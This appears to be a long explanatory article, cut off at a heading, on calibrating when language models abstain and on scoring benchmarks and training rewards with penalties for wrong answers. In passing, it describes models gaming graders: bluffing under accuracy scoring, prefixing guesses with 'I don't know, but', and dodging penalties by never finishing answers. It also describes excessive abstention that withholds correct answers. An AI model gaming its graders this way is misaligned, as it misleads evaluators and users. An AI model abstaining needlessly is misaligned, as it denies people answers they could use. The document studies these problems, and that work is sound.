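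The two methods caught different errors, so they worked best together. On the 54% of questions that passed both the stricter debate and the agreement test, 96.3% of answers were right. With an error penalty of 9, those answers are good enough to give to someone who won't check them. Answers that passed only one test are not, because less than 80% of them were right. If checking is easy and reliable, even the answers that failed both tests are worth giving, since more than half were right.

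If the verifier lacks the relevant knowledge, filtering can keep the worse answers. With the same two models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 15.2% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the figures were 59.0% and 31.0%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a shrinking gap between the two figures warns of a weak verifier without any need for known answers, but calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were right, so the developer still needs graded questions.

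### A separately trained selector

With a few thousand graded answers, a developer can train a separate model, called a selector here, to judge the system's answers. In their October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA four times each, and a program graded the 8,000 answers against lists of accepted ones. They then trained a selector, Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, to predict whether an answer was right from only the question and the answer. They calibrated it on 500 more questions and tested it on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

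The selector's gains over the calibrated filter reported earlier, including the rise in coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%, are averages over the two thresholds. At 65%, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 85%, the filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong. Nearly all the extra coverage therefore came at the stricter threshold, the kind that suits answers few people will check.

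Terven and colleagues award 1 − t for a right answer and subtract t for a wrong one, which is the scale used here divided by 1 + λ. Their selector raised the average score per question from 0.024 to 0.042 (99% interval for the gain, 0.010 to 0.026). Using the same 8,000 graded answers only to recalibrate the original score produced no gain. The selector did better because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779.

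They also tried to improve the answering model itself through reinforcement learning, running each of four variants three times. In all three planned comparisons, the variant expected to do better did so on average, but results varied from run to run and every 99% interval included zero, so the comparisons are inconclusive. The twelve runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for training three copies of the selector.

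On NQ-Open, the second question set mentioned earlier, the selector scored −0.012 per question, against −0.031 for the filter and 0 for always abstaining. At the 65% threshold, a system loses points overall if more than 35% of its answers are wrong, and 45.7% of the selector's were. The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so it probably lost points partly because Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA and didn't recalibrate it for NQ-Open.

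Some of the errors were also grading mistakes. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The grading program had marked 62 of them wrong, but the reviewer judged 40 of those to be correct answers worded differently. The sample was not random, so the overall rate may differ. Correcting these labels left the TriviaQA gain almost unchanged and raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an interval that includes 0. A developer who calibrates with such a strict grader will get confidence figures that are too low, and the system will abstain too often.

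### What a statistical guarantee covers

The shares in a calibration table are estimates. In the worked example, 190 of the 200 top-scoring answers (95%) were right, but the true rate could easily be as low as 91%. Two kinds of method account for this uncertainty when setting the cutoff.

*Conformal abstention*, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe it, limits how often the system gives a wrong answer. Let α be the limit, n the number of calibration questions and E the number of wrong answers that score above a given cutoff. The developer picks the lowest cutoff for which

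(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Averaged over possible calibration sets, the system will then answer at most a share α of all new questions wrongly, counting those on which it abstains in the total. In the worked example, a limit of 6% allows a cutoff of 0.90, because 51/1,001 is 5.1%. But at that cutoff the system answers only 40% of questions, so one in eight of its answers is wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead limits selective risk, which is what users experience. Its method, *confidence-interval calibration*, computes an upper bound on the true selective risk at each cutoff and picks the lowest cutoff whose bound is within the limit.

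Suppose the risk limit is 10%, and the developer accepts a 5% chance that an unlucky calibration sample leads to a cutoff whose true risk exceeds it. With five cutoffs to try, each bound may fail 1% of the time. At a cutoff of 0.95, the observed risk is 5.0% and the exact bound for 10 errors in 200 answers is 9.8%, so the cutoff passes. A simpler formula adds √(ln(100)/400), or 10.7 percentage points, to the observed risk. That gives 15.7%, and no cutoff passes. The limit then counts as unattainable, and the system has to abstain on everything.

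In Dong and Shinnou's tests on TriviaQA with a 5% limit and the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. For Vicuna-7B, an older model, the method found no acceptable cutoff in 99 of 100 trials. Strict limits also require a lot of data, such as the 352 error-free drafts in the earlier office example.

A 10% limit on selective risk is weaker than a 90% answering threshold. A developer who answers as many questions as the observed risk allows could add half of the band from 0.90 to 0.95 to the top band, for a total of 270 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If nobody checks, the score is 0, compared with +100 for the top band alone. The added answers lose a point each on average, but the top band's answers are accurate enough to keep the overall risk within the limit. Where a wrong answer has a known penalty, the developer should use the threshold to set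 the cutoff and the risk guarantee as a safety check.

### Why a cutoff fitted in one domain may fail in another

Both kinds of guarantee assume *exchangeability*, which in practice means the calibration questions resemble a random sample of the questions the system will receive.

A cutoff can fail even if only the mix of questions changes. Suppose that of the 200 answers in the top band, 150 concern federal law, with 3 wrong, and 50 concern state law, with 7 wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. If the system moves to a firm where those proportions are reversed, about 22 answers in 200 will be wrong, or 11%. The model is still just as accurate on each kind of question, but with an error penalty of 9 and no checking, the same cutoff now loses points.

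Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found this with school science questions. They set a 10% limit that a cutoff should break at most 5% of the time. When the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same, a single cutoff broke the limit in 11% of trials, which they attribute to the small calibration set. That rose to as much as 47% when the mix shifted. With an unchanged mix, separate cutoffs by difficulty never broke the limit in 500 trials for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. A developer who wants separate cutoffs for, say, citations and drug doses will likewise need enough graded questions of each kind.

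Moving a cutoff to a harder task is riskier than moving it to an easier one. *SCOPE* (2026) sets cutoffs for models that judge which of two answers is better. With a 10% limit on errors, a cutoff fitted on an easy benchmark led to error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. When cutoffs were moved from harder benchmarks to easier ones, error rates stayed below 7%, so the system abstained more than it had to.

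Some cutoffs still work on data they weren't set on. *CARE* (2026), which limits omissions in medical summaries, reports that cutoffs moved between datasets stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, because they had left a wide margin. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that cutoffs for long factual answers came close to their target risk on a second benchmark. A developer can't know in advance whether a cutoff will work in a new domain, so they should grade a sample of answers there before relying on it.

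Calibration tends to degrade more than ranking when a confidence signal is used in a new setting. When Althoubi fitted a confidence formula on one family of models and applied it to another, the formula kept most of its ranking ability, but in one case its calibration error was 34 percentage points instead of 10. A correction can even do harm when the questions change. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction that was accurate on familiar questions did worse than raw token probabilities when it was moved from one set of math problems to another.

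Refitting corrects calibration, but it can't make a model capable of a task that is too hard for it. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes small models that pick out names in financial text. As the text became less like the training material, the probability of the whole output lost the most value as a confidence signal, and agreement lost the least. On the least familiar text, the smallest model made an error in about 95% of sentences, and no signal separated out a usefully large group of correct ones.

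A system can also keep adjusting its cutoff after deployment. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating helps evaluate every cutoff that would have let the answer through, so the system learns quickly. With a 10% error limit and a changing mix of questions from TriviaQA and NQ (the source of NQ-Open), the overall error rate was between 7% and 14%. The rate was 5 to 7% on TriviaQA but 16 to 21% on the harder NQ questions, because the method controls only the overall rate.

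The ratings in that experiment came from a model that had been given the correct answers. Real users can rate a code fix nearly as well because they can run it. But a patient may give a thumbs-up to a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible, and every such rating would lower the cutoff. For answers that users can't check, the developer should ignore user ratings and periodically pay experts to grade a new random sample. The sample should include answers that the system withheld, because otherwise nobody would notice if the cutoff became too strict.

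## Scoring benchmarks so that guessing pays only where it should

Giving a model a sensible cutoff may lower its place in public rankings. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, report *accuracy*, the share of all questions a model gets right. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score 0, so a model can only lose points by withholding its weak guesses.

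### Why guessing wins on accuracy

If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this kind of grading, guessing is better whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

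When wrong answers carry no penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher on SimpleQA than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, so deducting a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but abstaining more often tends to lower its accuracy, and developers choose training methods partly by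 benchmark scores.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software benchmark SWE-bench and the difficult exam HLE. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help with the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors. So WildBench may also score a bluff higher than an honest abstention.

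HLE also reports calibration error, but that can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has zero calibration error if it gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence in each answer. A model can also have the worst possible calibration error without ever misinforming anyone, if it answers every question correctly but reports 0% confidence each time.

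### Stating the penalty in the question

The classic way to discourage unwarranted guessing is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), as in Chow's rule. L should reflect how often people catch errors and how much effort checking takes, as well as the error penalty λ, so it is not quite the same as λ.

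Without L, a model can't determine which threshold to apply. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, test questions that include the scoring rules for right answers, errors and abstentions. For L = 1, the instructions might be that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, the instructions would be to make a best guess. The same model can then guess freely on one question and abstain on the next.

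A benchmark can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t = L/(1 + L) and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives

- (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1 for a right answer,
- 0 for an abstention,
- −t/(1 − t) = −L for a wrong answer.

A benchmark can discourage guessing by deducting L points for each wrong answer or by awarding L/(L + 1) points for each abstention. Under both versions, a correct answer earns 1 point and any other outcome earns 0. Adding L to each question's score under the penalty and dividing by L + 1 gives its score under the reward, so both versions imply the same confidence threshold for answering and rank models in the same order. With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 under the reward. A model that gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40 scores 50 − 30 = 20 with the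 penalty, or 50 + 30 = 80 with the reward.

Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstaining in their main experiment because that rule is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small trial with penalties for wrong answers suggested similar performance. The penalty is clearer for published results because a model that always abstains scores 0. Under the reward, the same model scores 75%, which a reader could mistake for a good result.

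### An experiment with four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency filter, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

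Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the filter, then with it.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
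| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The filter lowers it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions each model got wrong. For GPT-5, the filter cut that share from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

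The second column shows that a penalty is enough to make the filter look worthwhile, even when the models aren't told about it. Stating the penalty also lets the models adjust to it. Without the filter, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating that there was no penalty helped Claude Opus 4.5 most. It had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Its low score in the first column was partly due to caution, which ordinary accuracy doesn't separate from ignorance.

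The filter's small gains in the third column, where L = 0, come from a second attempt. The instructions there say to guess, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer could have used that version under ordinary accuracy scoring too.

Kalai and colleagues also set the penalty L to 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the filter still improved their scores. Without the filter, though, all four scored below 0 at both penalties and would have done better by never answering, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave at L = 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The four models' scores aren't fairly comparable, since each ran on its default settings and some used more computation than others.

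### One set of results under several scores

Suppose two models, Bold and Careful, take the same test of 100 four-option questions. Bold answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Careful gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40.

Bold has higher accuracy than Careful, 60% to 55%. The *net score*, which Kalai and colleagues take from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so L is 1. Careful has the higher net score, 50 to 20.

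Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a benchmark built around nearly the same score. They work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and their test has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. With C right answers, E wrong ones, P partly right ones and A abstentions, their index is

100 × (C − E)/(C + P + E + A).

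A partly right answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, scores 0. Bold and Careful gave no partly right answers, so their index values equal their net scores.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, scores the probabilities a model assigns to all the options, including "I don't know". If the right option gets probability r, the wrong ones together get w, and "I don't know" gets k, the *distributional correctness score* is

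(r − w)(1 − k).

In one of Burns's examples, two models have the same accuracy because both put 40% probability on the right option. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores +0.12.

Suppose Bold always gives its chosen option 60% and splits the other 40% equally among the other three. Under this score, it gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it is right and 0.13 − 0.87 = −0.73 when it is wrong, for a total of about −17. When Careful answers, it gives its choice 90% and "I don't know" 10%, so it gets 0.81 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. When it abstains, it gives "I don't know" 100% and gets 0. Its total is about 41.

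| Score on 100 questions | Bold | Careful | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 60 | 55 | Bold |
| Net score and AA-Omniscience index (L = 1) | 20 | 50 | Careful |
| Distributional correctness, times 100 | −17 | 41 | Careful |
| Score with L = 9 | −300 | 10 | Careful |

The ranking flips where 60 − 40L equals 55 − 5L, at L = 1/7, or a threshold of 12.5%. Below that threshold, Bold's five extra right answers outweigh its 35 extra errors.

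Burns's score is useful for seeing where a model puts its doubt, but developers shouldn't use it to judge confidence. Bold scores −17 with well-calibrated 60% figures, but would score +20 if it claimed 100% confidence in the same answers. A model does best under this score by claiming certainty when it is more than 50% sure of an answer, and by putting everything on "I don't know" when it is less than 50% sure of every option. Burns acknowledges that the score is not a *proper scoring rule*, which is a score on which a model does best by reporting its true probabilities. He argues that a factual question has one fixed answer, so the aim should be trustworthy behavior instead of calibrated probabilities. But a user deciding whether to check an answer needs an accurate probability.

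Burns tested six small models on 12 existing benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model scored below 0. The highest score was 0.19, by a model whose accuracy on the same questions was 0.68.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*,

E/(P + E + A).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get fully right. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the answers the model gave. Bold has a selective risk of 40% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it guessed on every question it couldn't answer. If it had gotten 99 questions right and one wrong, its hallucination rate would still be 100%.

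When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These figures imply that Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, which puts their index values near 0 and −10. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

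Scores are now much higher. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from this autumn show a different leader on each measure.

| Measure | Leader | Next two |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48; Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Same model at a lower effort setting, 67%; Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
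| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%; Command A+, 14% |

Combining the measures, Fable 5.1 must have gotten about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models are close to real versions of Bold and Careful. Fable 5.1 scores higher when L is below about 0.5, so it is the better choice if users can catch errors easily, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if they can't. These results were obtained under the benchmark's own instructions, which rank admitting ignorance above a wrong answer but don't specify by how much. Other instructions might change how often each model abstains.

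Accuracy and the hallucination rate are more informative when reported separately than when combined in a weighted sum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index of model ability, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 68.8%. If it instead answers one of those ten correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71.0%. The extra right answer adds 0.10 points to the overall index through accuracy but subtracts 0.11 through the hallucination rate, so the model's overall score falls slightly.

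### Accuracy over several attempts

Some benchmarks let a model try each question several times. *Pass@k* is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10% and k = 10, that chance is about 65%.

Counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct is the right measure for a user with a quick, reliable checker. Someone who wants a Lean proof can run every attempt through the kernel and keep one that passes. Without a checker, a user has ten different answers and no way to choose between them. If only one is right, picking at random finds it 10% of the time.

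The next table assumes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, and a user who takes the first answer that passes the check. The 64% is the earlier rough estimate for the tests that come with software projects.

| Check | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 65.1% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Misses 1% of errors | 62.8% | 5.7% | 31.5% |
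| Misses 64% of errors | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| No check, first answer taken | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Pass@10 is 65.1% in every row, which roughly matches the user's experience in the first two rows but is far too high for the others. It also leaves out the effort of checking. A user with a perfect checker runs 6.5 checks on average, so if each check subtracts 0.05 points, the user gains about 0.33 points per question, half of what pass@10 suggests. On multiple-choice questions pass@k can be meaningless, because any model can reach a pass@4 of 100% by trying all four options.

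The opposite measure, *pass^k*, counts a question only if all k attempts are right, so it better suits people who use a system repeatedly without checking. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^5 of 59%. Artificial Analysis generally scores a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs, but uses pass^5 for a test of data analysis with spreadsheets and documents.

### Choosing the penalty from how people check

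The right L depends on the use that the benchmark stands for. Suppose a share q of users check an answer at cost c, and a share s of errors go unnoticed or come to light too late. On average a right answer is worth 1 − qc, because some users spend effort confirming it, and a wrong one is worth −(qc + sλ). Dividing both by 1 − qc puts a right answer back at 1 point, which gives

L = (qc + sλ)/(1 − qc).

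The threshold L/(1 + L) then equals (qc + sλ)/(1 + sλ), the formula derived earlier for a system whose users sometimes check its answers. A benchmark designer can proceed as follows.

1. Name the use, including who receives the answers and what they do with them.
2. Estimate c, q, s and λ for those people, with planted errors where possible.
3. Calculate L and state it in each question.
4. Grade the answers with a stricter check than the users have.
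5. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible estimates, and report whether the ranking changes.
6. Publish the numbers of right, wrong, partly right and withheld answers, so that readers with other uses can apply their own L.

The fourth step matters because errors that users miss should count against the model. If a benchmark grades patches with the same tests that users run, a wrong patch that passes those tests earns a full point. For a user whose tests miss 64% of errors, with λ = 2 and c = 0.001, L should be about 1.3. SWE-bench in effect sets L to 0 and also counts some missed errors as successes.

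The first example is a benchmark of Lean proofs for theorem statements that experts have vetted. Everyone runs the kernel, so q is 1. With c = 0.001, s = 0.001 and λ = 9, L is (0.001 + 0.009)/0.999, or about 0.01. L is so small that accuracy is close enough as a score, and so is pass@k if the benchmark also reports how much compute was used. If Bold and Careful had produced their results on this test, Bold would lead 59.6 to 54.9.

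In a legal research benchmark for the lawyers described earlier, half of the lawyers read the cited case, which lowers an answer's value by 0.20, and those who read it catch 90% of errors. Here s is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. With λ = 9, L is (0.10 + 4.95)/0.90, or about 5.6. Each question should include the rule that a wrong answer loses 5.6 points, which implies the 85% threshold found earlier. Careful would score about 27 and Bold about −164. The share of lawyers who read the case is uncertain, but as it rises from 30% to 70%, L falls from about 7.1 to 4.0, and Careful still scores well above Bold throughout that range.

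### Objections to penalties

Real users almost never say how much an error would hurt them, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. A model could do well on open rubrics by following the stated penalty and still misjudge the stakes when a patient asks about a rash. But in many products the developer writes the standing instructions and can estimate the penalty to include in them. For other products, a benchmark can describe the situation, for example that the user is a nurse who will look up the dose, and show the matching L only to the grader. Unlike questions that state the penalty, these test whether a model can work out a threshold as well as apply one.

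The harm from errors also varies too much for a single L to suit every question. A benchmark can group questions with similar consequences and give each group its own L. Some errors within a group will still be worse than others, but accuracy scoring, the usual alternative, isn't neutral, since it sets L to 0 for every question.

Hedged answers are harder to handle, because "I'm not sure, but it might be Ginet" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. Jackson and colleagues use a language model as the grader, and their instructions tell it to mark a similar answer as not attempted. That answer says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of whom is correct. A model could exploit this rule by putting "I don't know, but" before every guess, which would spare it any penalty when the guess was wrong. The grader should therefore count any specific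 suggestion as an answer.

A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by requiring both an answer and a probability on every question. Evaluators can then check calibration directly, and apply the threshold for any L to calculate what the model would have scored at that L. This doesn't test the model's own decisions about when to answer, so some questions should still let it choose whether to answer.

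Abstaining too often can also improve some scores. On AA-Omniscience before the October revision, Artificial Analysis listed the very small MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that rate even if it can answer almost no questions correctly, so the rate means little without accuracy beside it. The net score is harder to exploit, because a capable model lowers its expected score by withholding any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. However, Jackson and colleagues found that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error, which would lift many models above 0. It would also lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, so the benchmark would represent uses where errors matter less. If one point is the right penalty for a particular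 use, people would have been better off with no answers than with answers from the 33 lower-ranked models.

Scoring abstentions as zero assumes that they leave users no worse off, but some clinicians omitted needed treatments when an AI tool deferred to them. A benchmark for that kind of use should deduct points for abstentions as well as for wrong answers. If each abstention loses half a point, a model that abstains on all 100 questions scores −50 instead of 0.

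## Training a model with penalties for wrong answers

The penalty for wrong answers that discourages guessing on a benchmark can also be part of the reward in training. A model trained this way decides when to answer without a separate confidence score or cutoff. The method works well for one fixed penalty. But a developer whose users differ in how well they check answers would want one model that adjusts to a penalty stated in its prompt, and such a model has been much harder to train.

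### Why ordinary training favors guessing

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts questions with known answers, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A right answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model attempts one question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and two responses of "I don't know". Common training methods subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's *advantage*. Training then makes similar attempts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

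| Penalty for a wrong answer | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of each "I don't know" | Total for all six answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | +0.938 | −0.163 | −0.063 | +0.125 |
| 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Without a penalty, the advantages of the six answers add up to +0.25, so the update makes the model more likely to answer this question, even though five of the six answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, the total is −1.0 and the model becomes more likely to abstain. A penalty of 0.1 still favors answering, because one answer in six (17%) was right, which is above the 9% threshold that this penalty implies.

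If none of the eight attempts is right, the ordinary reward is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing. With a penalty for wrong answers, any abstentions score above the average, so the model learns to abstain on questions it can't solve.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty for wrong answers on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using factual questions that came with retrieved documents. Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Training that treated abstentions like errors raised the share of right answers to 60.3%, but the model almost stopped abstaining and still got 39.5% wrong. With rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on 24.0%. Compared with treating abstentions like errors, this removed about five wrong answers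 for each right answer lost.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the answering threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. That threshold is too high for a programmer with a good test suite and far too low for a patient choosing a drug.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions a reward of −0.5 or +0.5, which is equivalent to deducting 1/3 of a point or 3 points per error. They concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they scored the models by deducting one point per error, which favors the model trained with 0 because that reward is equivalent to the same penalty. If each error deducts three points instead, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions, and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6.

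### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* applies the same idea with a range of penalties and calls the method Reinforced Hesitation. Training repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a question, with an instruction that allows "I don't know".
2. Sample several attempts, and score each one +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −L if it is wrong.
3. Deduct a further 0.5L if the program can't read the answer, for example because the model ran past the length limit.
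4. Make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

The paper's own penalty, λ, combines the consequences of an error with how hard the answer is to verify. The benchmark penalty L from the previous section is a better choice because it also reflects how users check answers. L was 5.6 for the lawyers and only 0.01 for Lean proofs of vetted statements, for which ordinary training is good enough.

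The deduction for unreadable answers grows with L so that training still discourages overlong responses when L is large. Before training, the small model in the first experiments ran past the 4,096-token limit on about 90% of the harder problems. Such a response counts as wrong and also incurs the extra deduction, so at L = 20 it scores −30, while a readable wrong answer scores −20. If the extra deduction were always 0.5, the overlong response would score −20.5, and the model would have little incentive to finish within the limit.

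*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a risk of penalizing wrong answers when unfinished attempts score 0. Under a strict token limit, models trained with a penalty reasoned for longer, ran out of tokens more often and submitted fewer right answers than models trained with ordinary rewards. In effect, they could avoid the penalty by never finishing. The paper recommends using ordinary rewards to train a model to solve problems, and setting the rule for abstaining separately.

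### Results on puzzles, mathematics and medical questions

The first test of Reinforced Hesitation used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out which of five to seven inhabitants are knights. The researchers trained six copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, changing only the penalty for wrong answers from one copy to the next.

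Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got about 2 or 3% wrong. It abstained on 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

With a penalty of 10, fewer than 1% of answers were wrong, but training was less smooth. About a quarter of the way through, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by the end it abstained on only about 10%. A developer who had stopped the run early would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

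The second test used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column of the table shows each model's score with 10 points deducted per error.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right | Points per 100 problems at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 25 |
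| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 35 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removes about six wrong answers for each right answer lost. But raising it from 5 to 10 removes 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems and loses 19 right ones, so this increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

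The models chose reasonably well when to abstain. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained most of the time on 154 of the 2,538 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 34% of attempts at those problems right. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained most of the time on 878 problems, and the unpenalized model got 75% of attempts at those right. A model trained with a strict penalty therefore withholds many answers that would have been correct, as happens with any strict threshold.

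These results are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same problems to choose the best version of each model and to report its performance. Also, between 10 and 21% of the answers the grading program marked wrong differed from the correct answer only in notation. A model trained with such a grader may learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

In the third test, on multiple-choice medical exam questions, a high penalty made a weak model much safer but left it answering very few questions. As the penalty rose from 0 to 5, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that were right rose from 50% to 87%, but the share of questions it answered fell from nearly 100% to 7%. The results were similar on a second exam with much longer questions that the model had not trained on.

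### When a model stops answering altogether

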